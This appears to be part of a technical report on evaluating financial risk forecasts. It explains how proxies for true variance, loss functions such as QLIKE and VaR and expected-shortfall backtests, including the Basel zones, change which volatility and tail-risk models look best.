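The simplest proxy for a day's variance is the squared daily return. If the return is r = σz, where σ is the day's true volatility and z is a random shock with mean 0 and variance 1, then r² = σ²z². Because z² averages 1, r² is an unbiased estimate of the variance, σ². Researchers therefore usually score forecasts of variance rather than volatility.

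On any single day, the squared return can be far from the variance. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the squared return is less than 0.45 times the variance on half of all days and more than 2.7 times the variance on one day in ten. Suppose the true volatility is 1% every day, so the variance is 1 in squared percentage points. A return of −0.7% gives a proxy of 0.49, and a return of 2% gives a proxy of 4. A correct forecast of 1 would seem wrong on both days.

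### The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression

The usual way to score volatility forecasts is a regression that Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed in 1969:

proxy = a + b × forecast + error

If the forecasts are calibrated, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. An intercept of 0 with a slope of 0.5 means the forecasts are twice as high as they should be. A positive intercept with a slope below 1 means the forecasts vary too much, so the high ones are too high and the low ones too low.

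The R² of this regression is the squared correlation between forecast and proxy, so it does not account for the intercept or the slope. Pollok (2022), in *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample*, forecast the daily variance of every share in the S&P 500 between 1993 and 2019. For the average firm, a model built on factors common to all shares had an R² of 0.458 and a slope of 0.27, while a much simpler model had an R² of 0.469 and a slope of 0.88. With an intercept close to zero, a slope of 0.27 means that the first model's forecasts were almost four times too high. Its RMSE was more than three times the simpler model's.

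A slope slightly below 1 is less worrying. Andersen and Bollerslev (1998) note in *Answering the Skeptics* that estimation error in the forecasts pulls the slope down even when the model is correct.

### GARCH forecasts with an R² of 0.047

Large price moves tend to follow large price moves. The GARCH(1,1) model, which Bollerslev introduced in 1986, captures this with one equation:

tomorrow's variance = ψ + α × today's squared return + β × today's variance

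Andersen and Bollerslev fitted the GARCH(1,1) model to five years of daily returns on the Deutschmark and the yen against the dollar, ending in September 1992. For the mark, ψ was 0.022, α was 0.068 and β was 0.898. The long-run average variance is ψ/(1 − α − β), or 0.65, which is a volatility of 0.8% a day. If the mark moves 2% on a day when the variance is at that average, the variance forecast for the next day is 0.022 + 0.068 × 4 + 0.898 × 0.65 = 0.88, a volatility of 0.94%. Half of the increase in variance fades in about 20 days.

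They forecast the variance on each of the next 260 weekdays and regressed the squared returns on the forecasts. The R² was 0.047 for the mark and 0.026 for the yen. When they measured the daily returns at midnight instead of noon Greenwich time, the values fell to 0.021 and 0.012.

Scores like these were normal. Andersen and Bollerslev list earlier studies of shares, bonds and currencies with R² values from 0.001 to 0.106. Some researchers had concluded that volatility models were of little practical use, even though the models fitted past data well.

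### Why a perfect forecast scores so low

Suppose a forecast equals the true variance every day. Its R² is then the variance of σ² divided by the variance of r², and it has a ceiling:

1. Let κ be the average of z⁴, called the kurtosis of the shocks. If the shocks are independent of the volatility, the average of r⁴ is κ times the average of σ⁴.
2. The variance of r² is therefore κE(σ⁴) − (E(σ²))², and the variance of σ² is E(σ⁴) − (E(σ²))².
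3. Let m = (E(σ²))²/E(σ⁴). It is 1 if volatility never changes and approaches 0 as volatility becomes more erratic. Dividing both variances by E(σ⁴) gives R² = (1 − m)/(κ − m).
4. This is largest when m is 0, where it equals 1/κ.

For normal shocks, κ is 3, so even a perfect forecast can't have an R² above 1/3. If extreme shocks are more common and κ is 6, the ceiling is 1/6.

Real volatility is not erratic enough to come near the ceiling. For a GARCH(1,1) model, the expected R² can be worked out from α and β. Let v be the surprise in today's squared return, r² − σ². The model's equation becomes:

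tomorrow's variance = ψ + (α + β) × today's variance + αv

The variance of σ² is then α²Var(v)/(1 − (α + β)²). The variance of r² is the variance of σ² plus Var(v). Dividing the first by the second cancels Var(v) and leaves:

R² = α²/(1 − β² − 2αβ)

This is 0.0046/0.0715, or 0.064, for the mark and 0.096 for the yen. A trader who knew the true variance every day would therefore expect an R² of 0.06 to 0.10 against squared returns. The actual scores were somewhat lower, but 260 days is a short test. The model also ignores the extra volatility after weekends and holidays, which makes its forecasts too high on ordinary days.

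A good model can therefore have a low R². Because a bad model can too, Andersen and Bollerslev needed a better proxy to tell good models from bad ones.

### Realised variance

Realised variance is the sum of the squared returns over many short intervals in the day, such as five minutes each. Each squared return is a noisy estimate of the variance in its own interval, and the noise averages out in the sum. If volatility is constant during the day and there are n intervals, the standard error of the realised variance is √(2/n) times the true variance. The standard error is therefore 141% of the true variance for a single daily return and 8% for the 288 five-minute intervals in a 24-hour currency market.

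Andersen and Bollerslev simulated a million days of trading in which volatility behaved as their estimates implied. The squared daily return, used as the benchmark for forecasts, had a mean squared error (MSE) of 1.138 as a measure of the day's true variance. The true variance had a variance of only 0.166 across days, so the noise in the benchmark was almost seven times as large as the variation to be forecast. Measured against the true variance, the GARCH forecasts had an MSE of 0.084, giving an R² of 1 − 0.084/0.166, or about 0.49.

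They then scored the real forecasts again with better proxies. The forecasts are the same in every row.

| Returns used for the proxy | Mark, simulated R² | Mark, actual R² | Yen, simulated R² | Yen, actual R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.089 | 0.025 |
| Eight-hour | 0.151 | 0.133 | 0.198 | 0.095 |
| Hourly | 0.383 | 0.331 | 0.419 | 0.237 |
| Five-minute | 0.483 | 0.479 | 0.488 | 0.392 |
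| True variance | 0.495 | – | 0.495 | – |

The R² for the mark rose tenfold without any change to the model. The yen's R² was lower than the simulation implied, partly because of a few sudden jumps in its exchange rate. Without the two most volatile days, the yen's R² was 0.456.

Two vendors may report R² values of 0.45 and 0.05 for the same volatility model if they test it against different proxies for the true volatility. A reader needs to know which proxy each vendor used before comparing the two values.

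Realised variance is an imperfect measure of risk. At very short intervals, trades alternate between the buying and the selling price, which inflates the measured variance. Five-minute intervals are the usual compromise between reducing this error and keeping enough data. Stock markets also close overnight, so the realised variance of a share leaves out the price change between one day's close and the next day's open. A forecast with a good R² against daytime variance may therefore miss some of the risk to a bank that holds the share overnight.

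If there are no intraday prices, the day's high and low are a good substitute. Patton (2006), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, calculates that the squared difference between the logarithms of the high and the low, divided by 2.77, is an unbiased proxy under simple assumptions. This proxy is about as accurate as a realised variance from five intraday returns.

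### Correcting for the remaining noise

Even a good realised variance contains some noise, which lowers the R². Andersen, Bollerslev and Meddahi (2005), in *Correcting the Errors*, estimate the size of this noise from the fourth powers of the intraday returns and remove it:

corrected R² = R² × variance of the proxy / (variance of the proxy − variance of the noise)

They applied this to forecasts of exchange rate volatility, using a proxy built from half-hour returns. For the mark, the correction raised the one-day-ahead R² from 0.219 to 0.314, which implies that 30% of the variation in the proxy was noise. It raised the ten-day-ahead R² only from 0.374 to 0.411, because the noise partly averages out over ten days. The correction multiplies every model's R² by the same factor, so it doesn't change which model is best.

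The same study shows that R² depends on the scale. Before any correction, the mark's R² was 0.219 for the variance, 0.351 for its square root and 0.431 for its logarithm. Taking roots or logarithms reduces the influence of the few extreme days, which are the hardest to forecast. A developer who reports R² for log volatility can therefore report about twice the R² of an equally good forecaster who reports it for the variance.

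### Ranking forecasts with a noisy proxy

An analyst choosing between two models may only need the scores to rank them correctly, and whether they do depends on the loss function. Patton calls a loss function robust if, on average, it ranks any two forecasts the same way against any unbiased proxy as it does against the true variance. Hansen and Lunde gave a sufficient condition for this in 2006, and Patton later worked out the complete class of robust loss functions.

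The two best-known members are squared error and QLIKE, which is short for quasi-likelihood. If x is the proxy and h is the forecast variance, they are:

- Squared error: (x − h)²
- QLIKE: x/h − log(x/h) − 1

Squared error and QLIKE are both zero when the forecast equals the proxy. Squared error is the only robust loss function that depends solely on the difference between forecast and proxy, and QLIKE is the only one that depends solely on their ratio.

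Squared error and QLIKE work with a noisy measure of risk, x, because of how x enters the difference between two forecasts' losses. For squared error, the loss of forecast h₁ minus the loss of forecast h₂ is h₁² − h₂² − 2x(h₁ − h₂). For QLIKE it is x/h₁ − x/h₂ + log(h₁/h₂). In both cases x appears only multiplied by a quantity known beforehand, so noise that averages zero cancels out over many days.

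Absolute error doesn't have this property. Suppose the true variance is 1 every day, returns are normal and the proxy is the squared daily return. The table shows the expected loss of three forecasts.

| | Forecast 0.5 | Forecast 1 | Forecast 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error against the true variance | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Squared error against squared returns | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| QLIKE against the true variance | 0.31 | 0 | 0.07 |
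| QLIKE against squared returns | 1.58 | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Absolute error against the true variance | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Absolute error against squared returns | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.20 |

The noise adds 2 to every forecast's average squared error and 1.27 to its average QLIKE score, so the perfect forecast still scores best on both. On absolute error, the forecast of 0.5 scores best. A bank that chose its model by absolute error would underestimate volatility by 29%, and its value at risk by about as much.

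Average absolute error is lowest for a forecast of the median squared return, which is only 0.45 times the variance. Under the same assumptions, Patton finds that other popular measures also give their best score to a forecast that differs from the true variance. That forecast is 0.64 times the true variance for the squared error of the volatility, about a quarter of the true variance for the squared error of the logarithms, and three times the true variance for (x/h − 1)².

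These errors are large enough to mislead a statistical test. Patton calculates that, with typical GARCH parameters, an analyst who compared forecasts by the squared error of the volatility would need 145 days of data to reject the true variance in favour of a forecast 36% lower. Many papers report this measure for volatility in the form of RMSE.

A better proxy removes most of the problem. When the proxy is built from five-minute returns on the New York Stock Exchange, 78 a day, the best-scoring forecast is 0.99 times the true variance under both absolute error and the squared error of the volatility.

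### Objections to squared error and QLIKE

Squared error gives most of the weight to a few turbulent days. Suppose a forecast is 20% too low on a day when the variance is 1 and on another when it is 25. The squared errors are 0.04 and 25, so the second day counts 625 times as much, whereas QLIKE gives both days the same score, 0.027. A risk manager may want turbulent days to count more, but a handful of days can then decide which model ranks first. When the proxy is the squared return, Patton's test of whether the difference between two models is significant also requires a finite average of the eighth power of returns under squared error, which is doubtful for assets with frequent extreme moves. Under QLIKE, the test requires a finite average of only slightly more than the fourth power.

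QLIKE penalizes underestimates more than overestimates of the same size. In the table, a forecast that is too low by 0.5 has a loss of 0.31, more than four times the loss of one that is too high by 0.5. This suits a bank worried about holding too little capital better than it suits an options trader, who could lose as much by overestimating volatility as by underestimating it by the same amount.

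A forecast close to zero can make QLIKE enormous. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) therefore replaces any volatility forecast below 0.000001 with that number and records each replacement. This keeps the loss finite, but a single forecast of 0.000001 still has a loss of about 40 billion if the actual volatility is 20%, recorded as 0.2.

Some authors use a shorter version of QLIKE, log h + x/h, which leaves out the terms that don't depend on the forecast. Both versions give the same difference in loss between two models, but the percentage difference changes. With a true variance of 1, the forecast of 1.5 has a loss 76% lower than the forecast of 0.5 under the full version and 18% lower under the shorter one. A claim that a model "reduces QLIKE by 20%" therefore means little unless the author gives the formula.

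Both loss functions rank forecasts correctly only if the proxy is unbiased. *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* (2026) uses QLIKE with a proxy based on the intraday price range, and warns that QLIKE alone doesn't make the results valid for the total variance of returns.

Patton's guarantee also applies to the long-run average. Wang, An and Zhu (2021), in *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies*, point out that a noisy proxy can still make the worse forecast rank first in a short test. They propose proxies that limit the influence of extreme returns, and these gave steadier rankings on small samples of Bitcoin data.

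*Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (Holzmann and Klar, 2022) shows how much the proxy matters in a test of ordinary length. Holzmann and Klar simulated returns from a GARCH(1,1) model and compared the GARCH forecasts with those of a cruder model, ARCH(1), on 1,000 days. The test statistic is the average difference in loss divided by its standard error, and a value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level.

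| Loss function and proxy | Test statistic in favour of the correct model |
|---|---|
| Squared error, squared daily returns | 0.79 |
| Squared error, realised variance | 3.98 |
| QLIKE, realised variance | 5.59 |

With squared daily returns, almost four years of trading days weren't enough to show that the correct model was better.

Squared error and QLIKE can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, and in practice all forecasts are imperfect. Patton compared two forecasts of the variance of IBM shares over 2,500 days. One was the average squared return of the last 60 days, and the other was RiskMetrics, which gives recent days more weight. With realised variance as the proxy, RiskMetrics had a significantly lower QLIKE loss, while the 60-day average had a slightly lower squared error. Mincer-Zarnowitz tests rejected both forecasts as uncalibrated. Since both loss functions are robust,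 noise in the proxy doesn't explain the different rankings. The two functions weight errors differently, so the analyst has to decide which errors matter.

### The HAR model and its challengers

Once realised variance became available, researchers could forecast it directly from its own past. The standard benchmark is the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which Corsi proposed in 2009:

tomorrow's volatility = β₀ + β₁ × today's + β₂ × the average of the last 5 days + β₃ × the average of the last 22 days

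Suppose β₀ is 0.05 and the three weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25. If volatility is 2% today and averaged 1.5% over the week and 1.2% over the month, the forecast is 0.05 + 0.8 + 0.45 + 0.3 = 1.6%. A common variant, Log-HAR, uses logarithms, so its forecasts are always positive. Converting the result back requires a small upward correction, because otherwise the forecast would be close to the median rather than the mean.

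The HAR model is harder to beat than its simplicity suggests. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) found that, when given many additional predictors, random forests and neural networks forecast better than a broad set of HAR models, especially at longer horizons.

Foundation models have had less success. Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google's TimesFM 2.0 needed further training on the volatility data before it could compete with HAR on 21 share indices. In *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, Brini (2026) tested nine foundation models without such training against eight econometric models on 50 shares, currencies and futures.

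Six of the nine foundation models did not beat Log-HAR at any horizon. One day ahead, the nine models' QLIKE losses ranged from 0.984 to 1.535 times that of Log-HAR. Only Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), the smallest, with under a million parameters, beat Log-HAR at one, five and 22 days. Its QLIKE was 1.6% lower one day ahead, which means its typical error was less than 1% smaller. Brini estimates this is worth a few hundredths of a percent a year, before trading costs, to an investor who adjusts a holding to keep its volatility constant.

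Several of the other foundation models had lower squared errors than Log-HAR but higher QLIKE losses. They forecast lower variances, which QLIKE penalizes more. A developer can therefore make a foundation model look better or worse than Log-HAR by choosing the loss function. Similarly, *Deployment-Side Adaptiveness in Multi-Horizon Volatility Forecasting* (2026) notes that a model selected for its squared error on log variance may not be the best under QLIKE.

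Some of the difference between the models came from the overall level of their forecasts. When Brini rescaled all the forecasts with a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, several other foundation models were as accurate as TTM one day ahead. The simple average of TTM and Log-HAR was as accurate as the best single model because the two make different errors.

The ranking of new econometric models can also depend on the loss function. *Structured SDEs for Realized GARCH* (Yao, Chi and Gao, 2026) compared a new model with five established ones, including GARCH and HAR, on 17 share indices. The new model had the lowest absolute error on all 17, the lowest QLIKE on 15 and the lowest squared error on 12. On the Indian index, HAR had the lowest QLIKE but the highest squared error of the six models, while a GARCH variant had the lowest squared error. The new model had the lowest absolute error there but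 the highest QLIKE, as one would expect if its forecasts were often too low.

Their QLIKE score for the Singapore index is −0.12. The version of QLIKE with a minimum of zero can't be negative, so they must have used another one. Using another version doesn't affect the rankings, but it makes percentage improvements in their scores meaningless.

### Forecast errors and option profits

Pollok found that HAR was hard to beat on forecast error, then used the forecasts to trade straddles. A straddle combines the right to buy a share with the right to sell it at the same price, and it gains value when the share moves a lot in either direction. Each day, Pollok compared each share's forecast volatility with the volatility implied by its option prices, then bought straddles on the fifth of shares whose options looked cheapest and sold them on the fifth whose options looked most expensive.

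| Forecast | RMSE relative to HAR | QLIKE | Mincer-Zarnowitz R² | Daily Sharpe ratio of the portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.469 | 0.63 |
| LASSO, a regression that drops weak predictors | 1.1 | 0.34 | 0.391 | 0.57 |
| Past average of squared returns | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.323 | 0.58 |
| Average of several forecasts | 2.0 | 1.63 | 0.487 | 0.79 |
| Common factors plus HAR | 3.3 | 3.19 | 0.458 | 0.80 |

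The most profitable portfolio in the table used the forecasts with the largest errors. It earned 2.1% a day on average, compared with 1.4% for HAR. Pollok nevertheless concludes that marginal improvements in forecast error can lead to large portfolio gains.

Poor scaling doesn't harm a portfolio that uses only the ranking of the shares, but that doesn't explain why the common-factor model did better than HAR. The common-factor model also had a lower R² than HAR when Pollok compared shares on the same day (0.26 against 0.31).

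The profits are hard to believe. A daily Sharpe ratio of 0.80 annualizes to nearly 13, and even HAR's annualizes to 10. Pollok calculated the returns from the midpoint between the buying and selling prices and left out trading costs. The sample includes options with a gap between those prices of as much as half the midpoint. Buying such an option costs up to a quarter more than the midpoint, and that extra cost is many times the average daily return.

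## Measures for tail losses and credit losses

A one-day 99% value at risk (VaR) is the loss that should be exceeded on only 1% of days, not the expected loss. If a bank that breaks even on average forecasts a VaR of $10 million, the result on a typical day will be about $10 million away from that figure. Squared error treats this gap as error, so neither RMSE nor R² can evaluate a VaR forecast. The same problem arises with any forecast of something other than the average outcome.

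### Matching the loss function to the forecast

A forecaster who is unsure what will happen has to reduce many possible outcomes to one number. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that the loss function determines which number is best:

- Squared error, (y − ŷ)², is lowest on average when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. R² therefore favours the mean too.
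- Absolute error, |y − ŷ|, is lowest when the forecast is the median.
- Absolute percentage error, |y − ŷ|/y, is lowest at a kind of median that gives small outcomes extra weight, so the best forecast is lower still.
- Quantile loss, or "pinball" loss, is lowest when the forecast is a chosen quantile, such as the level that the outcome exceeds 1% of the time.

Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value that averages 1. A "statistician" knows how the values arise and forecasts each day's mean. An "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05.

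| | Squared error | Absolute error | Error divided by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Best possible forecast | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The pessimist has a lower absolute error than the statistician despite knowing nothing about the quantity being forecast. The statistician could have won by forecasting the median, but she wasn't told which loss function would apply. Gneiting recommends either announcing the loss function beforehand or naming the quantity wanted, such as the mean or a quantile, and then using a loss function that suits it. Businesses often choose a loss function with little regard for the quantity they want. In one 2007 survey that Gneiting cites, 44% of respondents used absolute percentage error and 9% used squared error.

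For a 99% VaR forecast v and an actual loss L, the quantile loss is:

- 0.99 × (L − v) if the loss exceeds the forecast
- 0.01 × (v − L) if it doesn't

Raising the forecast by $1 increases the penalty by one cent on each day without an exceedance and reduces it by 99 cents on each day with one. If exceedances occur on 2 days in 100, the higher forecast adds $0.98 in penalties and removes $1.98, so the forecast should go up. The two amounts are equal when exceedances occur on 1 day in 100, the rate that defines a 99% VaR.

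Suppose a bank's daily results follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $4.3 million. The correct VaR is then $10 million. The table compares this VaR with two lower forecasts, using zero as the benchmark for R².

| Forecast | Days with a larger loss | R² | Average quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 0 | $1.72 million |
| $5 million | 12% | −1.4 | $0.31 million |
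| $10 million | 1% | −5.4 | $0.11 million |

Among the forecasts compared, the best VaR forecast has the lowest R². A forecast of $15 million, which is too high, would have a lower R² still, at −12, and its quantile loss would rise to $0.15 million. R² falls as the forecast moves away from zero, so it can't be used to distinguish a correct VaR from one that is too high.

Quantile loss has variants, as squared error does. Gneiting notes that an analyst can apply the same increasing function, such as a logarithm, to both the forecast and the outcome before subtracting, and the correct VaR still scores best. Switching variants can change which of two imperfect VaR models ranks higher.

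### What "right on 99% of days" is worth

Any correct 99% VaR model is right on about 99% of days, and an equally good 95% model is right on about 95%. If a vendor advertises that its 99% model was right on 99% of days, the figure reflects the confidence level, not the quality of the forecasts.

A useless model can be right as often as the correct forecast. Suppose a bank reports a VaR of $1 billion on 98 days out of 100 and zero on two days picked at random. It will lose money on about one of those two days, so its VaR is also right on 99% of days. With the results in the table above, the model's average quantile loss would be about $9.8 million, more than 80 times that of the correct forecast.

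Still, a model with far too many exceedances is certainly wrong, and the usual test starts by counting them. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed it. Suppose a bank had seven exceedances in 250 days:

1. Find the observed rate: 7/250 = 2.8%.
2. Work out how likely the record is if the true rate is 1%: 0.01⁷ × 0.99²⁴³.
3. Do the same for the observed rate: 0.028⁷ × 0.972²⁴³.
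4. Divide the result of step 3 by the result of step 2, take the natural logarithm and double it. This gives 5.50.
5. Compare with 3.84, which the statistic should exceed about 5% of the time if the model is accurate. The model fails.

Six exceedances would give a statistic of 3.56, which passes. The test's 5% rejection rate for accurate models is only approximate when exceedances are this rare. A year with no exceedances gives a statistic of 5.03, so a model can fail for being too cautious, although an accurate model has such a year 8% of the time. Including failures from too many exceedances, the test rejects an accurate model in about 9.5% of years.

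Counting exceedances also misses many bad models. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, considers a bank that reports a VaR with a 3% exceedance rate as its 1% VaR. The reported VaR is about 20% too low if the bank's results are normally distributed, and up to 27% too low if extreme results are more common. Citing Kupiec, Campbell puts the chance of catching the bank at 65% with one year of data and roughly 90% with two. He gives the cut-off as eight exceedances, but with 250 days that cut-off would catch only 48% of such banks. A cut-off of seven would catch 62.5%, so the 65% figure is probably for a cut-off of seven.

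### Exceedances that come in runs

Kupiec's test uses only the number of exceedances, not their timing. Four exceedances in one week are more dangerous than four spread over a year, because the bank has no time to rebuild its capital between them. Clustered exceedances also suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets become more volatile.

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, argued that a forecast should be right given current conditions and not just on average. The test that follows from this asks whether an exceedance is more likely on the day after another one. Suppose a bank had exceedances on four consecutive days out of 250:

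1. Sort the 249 pairs of neighbouring days. In 244 pairs neither day has an exceedance, in one pair only the later day does, in one only the earlier day does, and in three both do.
2. Find the exceedance rate after a quiet day, 1/245 = 0.4%, and after an exceedance, 3/4 = 75%.
3. Find the rate with the two groups combined, 4/249 = 1.6%.
4. Calculate how likely the record is with the two separate rates and with the single rate. Double the logarithm of the ratio, which gives 23.5.
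5. Compare with 3.84. The model fails by a wide margin.

Kupiec's statistic for the same bank is 0.77, so the bank passes easily. The sum of the two statistics gives a joint test of the number and the timing, with a cut-off of 5.99.

The timing test only checks whether exceedances depend on what happened the day before. If the four exceedances had come a week apart in the same month, the statistic would have been 0.13. Campbell describes a later test by Christoffersen and Pelletier that uses the time between exceedances. In one of their simulations it detected a faulty model 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the test based on neighbouring days. The joint test can also be less effective than the timing test alone. Campbell gives the example of a 5% VaR with the right number of exceedances but a 20% chance that an exceedance is followed by another the next day. With a year of data, the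 timing test detects the problem 56% of the time and the joint test 50%.

In *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, Lopez (1998) ran 1,000 simulations of a year of returns with changing volatility and checked how often each test rejected a wrong model.

| Model | Kupiec's test | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility, 18% too low on average | 52% | 56% |
| VaR taken from the last 500 returns | 23% | 33% |
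| Moving average that adapts quickly | 5% | 7% |
| Correct volatility, extreme returns too common | 82% | 92% |

The test rejects the quick moving average 5% of the time, no more often than it rejects an accurate model. This low rejection rate does little harm, since the moving average's volatility forecasts are close to the truth. The 23% rejection rate for VaR taken from the last 500 returns is more worrying, because that VaR barely moves when volatility changes.

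Lopez also proposed giving each exceedance a penalty of 1 plus the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds VaR, and summing the penalties over the year. This score accounts for the size of exceedances but doesn't penalize a VaR that is too high. In the simulations, the model that made extreme returns too common never scored worse than the true model. A bank that reported a VaR of $1 trillion every day would score zero, the best possible score, although Lopez writes that accurate estimates will generally get the lowest score. Quantile loss avoids this problem because it penalizes every dollar of unnecessary VaR.

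### The Basel zones

Under the Basel Committee's rules, a bank that calculates its capital requirement with its own market-risk models must compare its one-day 99% VaR with its results over the last 250 trading days. The Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts the number of exceedances into three zones, each with a multiplier that scales the requirement. (Older documents call the amber zone yellow.) The probabilities in the table come from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

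| Exceedances | Zone | Multiplier | Chance for an accurate model | Chance if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5–9 | Amber | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

A model with twice the permitted exceedance rate has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. The Committee acknowledges this limitation and uses three zones because no single cut-off would both pass accurate models and catch inaccurate ones. It treats an amber result as a reason to ask questions about the model.

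The amber multipliers should bring a deficient model back to standard. Five exceedances in 250 days is a rate of 2%. If results follow a bell curve, a VaR with a 2% exceedance rate has to rise by 13% to become a 99% VaR, and the multiplier rises by 13%, from 1.50 to 1.70. But the multiplier rises only when the bank records enough exceedances. Suppose a model understates all of a bank's risk figures by 12%, which doubles the exceedance rate. Averaged over the possible counts, the multiplier would be 1.66, compared with 1.53 for an accurate model, and the bank would hold about 4% less capital than with an accurate model. The supervisor's power to disallow the model altogether should deter the bank from understating its risk.

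A bank has to count exceedances twice, once with its actual profit or loss and once with the hypothetical profit or loss it would have made by holding the previous day's positions unchanged, and report the larger number. According to the guidance, trading during the day can cause exceedances unrelated to any flaw in the model, and fee income can hide exceedances that the model's flaws would otherwise produce. A day with missing data counts as an exceedance. With its supervisor's consent, a bank may leave out an exceedance caused by a risk it can't model, if the capital it holds for that risk is greater than the day's loss.

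The limits for individual trading desks are looser. A desk can no longer use its model after more than 12 exceedances of the 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 of the 97.5% VaR. An accurate model would be expected to have 2.5 and about 6. According to the guidance's table, a desk whose losses exceed its 99% VaR on 5% of days, five times too often, would stay within the limit of 12 about 52% of the time.

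JP Morgan had two exceedances in a quarter of 65 days, so its forecast was right on 96.9% of days. An accurate model would have at least two exceedances in about 14% of such quarters. Since the add-on begins only with the fifth exceedance in 250 days, the bank presumably had at least three more in the preceding nine months.

The Basel standards bind a bank only through the laws and rules of its jurisdiction, which can differ in timing and detail. The multipliers depend on the framework. Lopez and Campbell describe US rules that took effect in 1998, which used the same three zones to set multipliers between 3 and 4 and applied them to VaR, not expected shortfall.

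### Scoring expected shortfall

Banks calculate their capital from the 97.5% expected shortfall (ES), but the zones are based on exceedances of the 99% VaR. For a normal distribution, the two measures are almost equal, at about 2.34 standard deviations for the ES and 2.33 for the VaR. When extreme losses are more common than in a normal distribution, two banks with the same VaR can have very different ES, and counting exceedances doesn't reveal the difference.

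Gneiting proved that no loss function exists for ES, which rules out the obvious remedy. A small example shows why. For simplicity, ES here is the average loss over the worst half of outcomes. Investment A always loses $10 million, so its ES is $10 million. Investment B has a 25% chance of losing $20 million and otherwise loses nothing. The worst half of its outcomes is split equally between losses of $20 million and zero, so its ES is also $10 million.

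Now a coin toss decides which investment the bank holds. The bank has a 12.5% chance of losing $20 million, a 50% chance of losing $10 million, and a 37.5% chance of losing nothing. Its average loss in the worst half of outcomes is now $12.5 million.

Suppose a loss function gave its best expected score to the correct ES. A forecast of $10 million would then score best for both A and B. The expected score for the coin toss is the average of the scores for A and B, so $10 million would score best there too, even though the correct ES is $12.5 million.

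VaR supplies the missing information. Once the analyst knows where the tail begins, ES is an ordinary average of the losses beyond that point. In *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015), Fissler and Ziegel proved that a loss function can grade VaR and ES as a pair. There are many such functions. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, give the general formula, and for positive ES forecasts it has a simple special case. With a VaR forecast v, an ES forecast e and an actual loss L at the 99% level:

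m = v + max(L − v, 0)/0.01

score = m/e + log e

If v is the correct VaR, m equals the true ES on average. The score then has the same form as the shorter version of QLIKE, with m as the proxy.

The bank from the start of the report lost an average of $15 million on its five worst days out of 500, and its largest loss was $27.5 million. With a VaR forecast of $10 million, m is $10 million on the other 495 days and $1,760 million on the worst day. The average of m over all 500 days is $15 million, which is the correct ES.

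| VaR forecast | ES forecast | Average of m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 15.0 | 3.735 |
| 10 | 15 | 15.0 | 3.708 |
| 10 | 18 | 15.0 | 3.724 |
| 12 | 15 | 15.5 | 3.741 |

The correct pair has the lowest score. The last row has the worst score of the four because its VaR is too high, even though its ES is correct. The score can therefore compare only pairs of VaR and ES forecasts, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out. A bank with the better ES forecast can score worse than a bank with the better VaR forecast.

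The ranking also depends on very few days. Without the $27.5 million loss, which fell on one day in two years, the average of m would be 11.5, and the ES forecast of 12 would score better than the forecast of 15.

*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) shows that an analyst can instead score the VaR forecast first and then, treating it as fixed, score ES as an average of the losses beyond it. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) tests VaR at several levels at once, which tests ES indirectly because ES is the average of all the VaRs beyond its own level. Nolde and Ziegel also consider replacing ES with the expectile, a risk measure that can be scored directly with a version of squared error that uses unequal weights. If losses follow a bell curve, the 99.855% expectile is about as large as the 99% VaR. However, the expectile is much harder to explain to a board than ES, which is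 the average loss on the worst days.

### Can anyone backtest expected shortfall?

Gneiting's proof started a dispute just as regulators were moving from VaR to ES. He had written that it "remains unclear how one might assess and compare CVaR forecasts" (CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is another name for ES). Some took this to mean that nobody could backtest ES.

Acerbi and Székely answered in 2014 that checking a model doesn't require a loss function, and proposed tests of their own. The best known uses the fact that if both forecasts are correct, the losses on exceedance days, each divided by that day's ES forecast, should add up to the expected number of exceedances:

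Z = 1 − (sum of L/e over the exceedance days) / (expected number of exceedances)

Z averages zero for a correct model and is negative when losses are worse than forecast. At the 97.5% level, a correct model has an average of 6.25 exceedances in 250 days. If results are normally distributed, the standard error of Z over that period is about 0.4, so a value below −0.7 is unlikely to occur by chance.

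With one year of data, the test mainly detects errors in VaR. If a bank's VaR is correct and its ES is 20% too low, Z averages −0.25, and the bank usually passes. If its VaR and ES are both 20% too low, Z averages about −1.5, because the number of exceedances more than doubles.

Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, accept that testing whether a model is correct needs no loss function, but object that such a test can't show which of two models is better. A supervisor can therefore check ES forecasts on their own with a test like Acerbi and Székely's, but needs the joint score to rank them.

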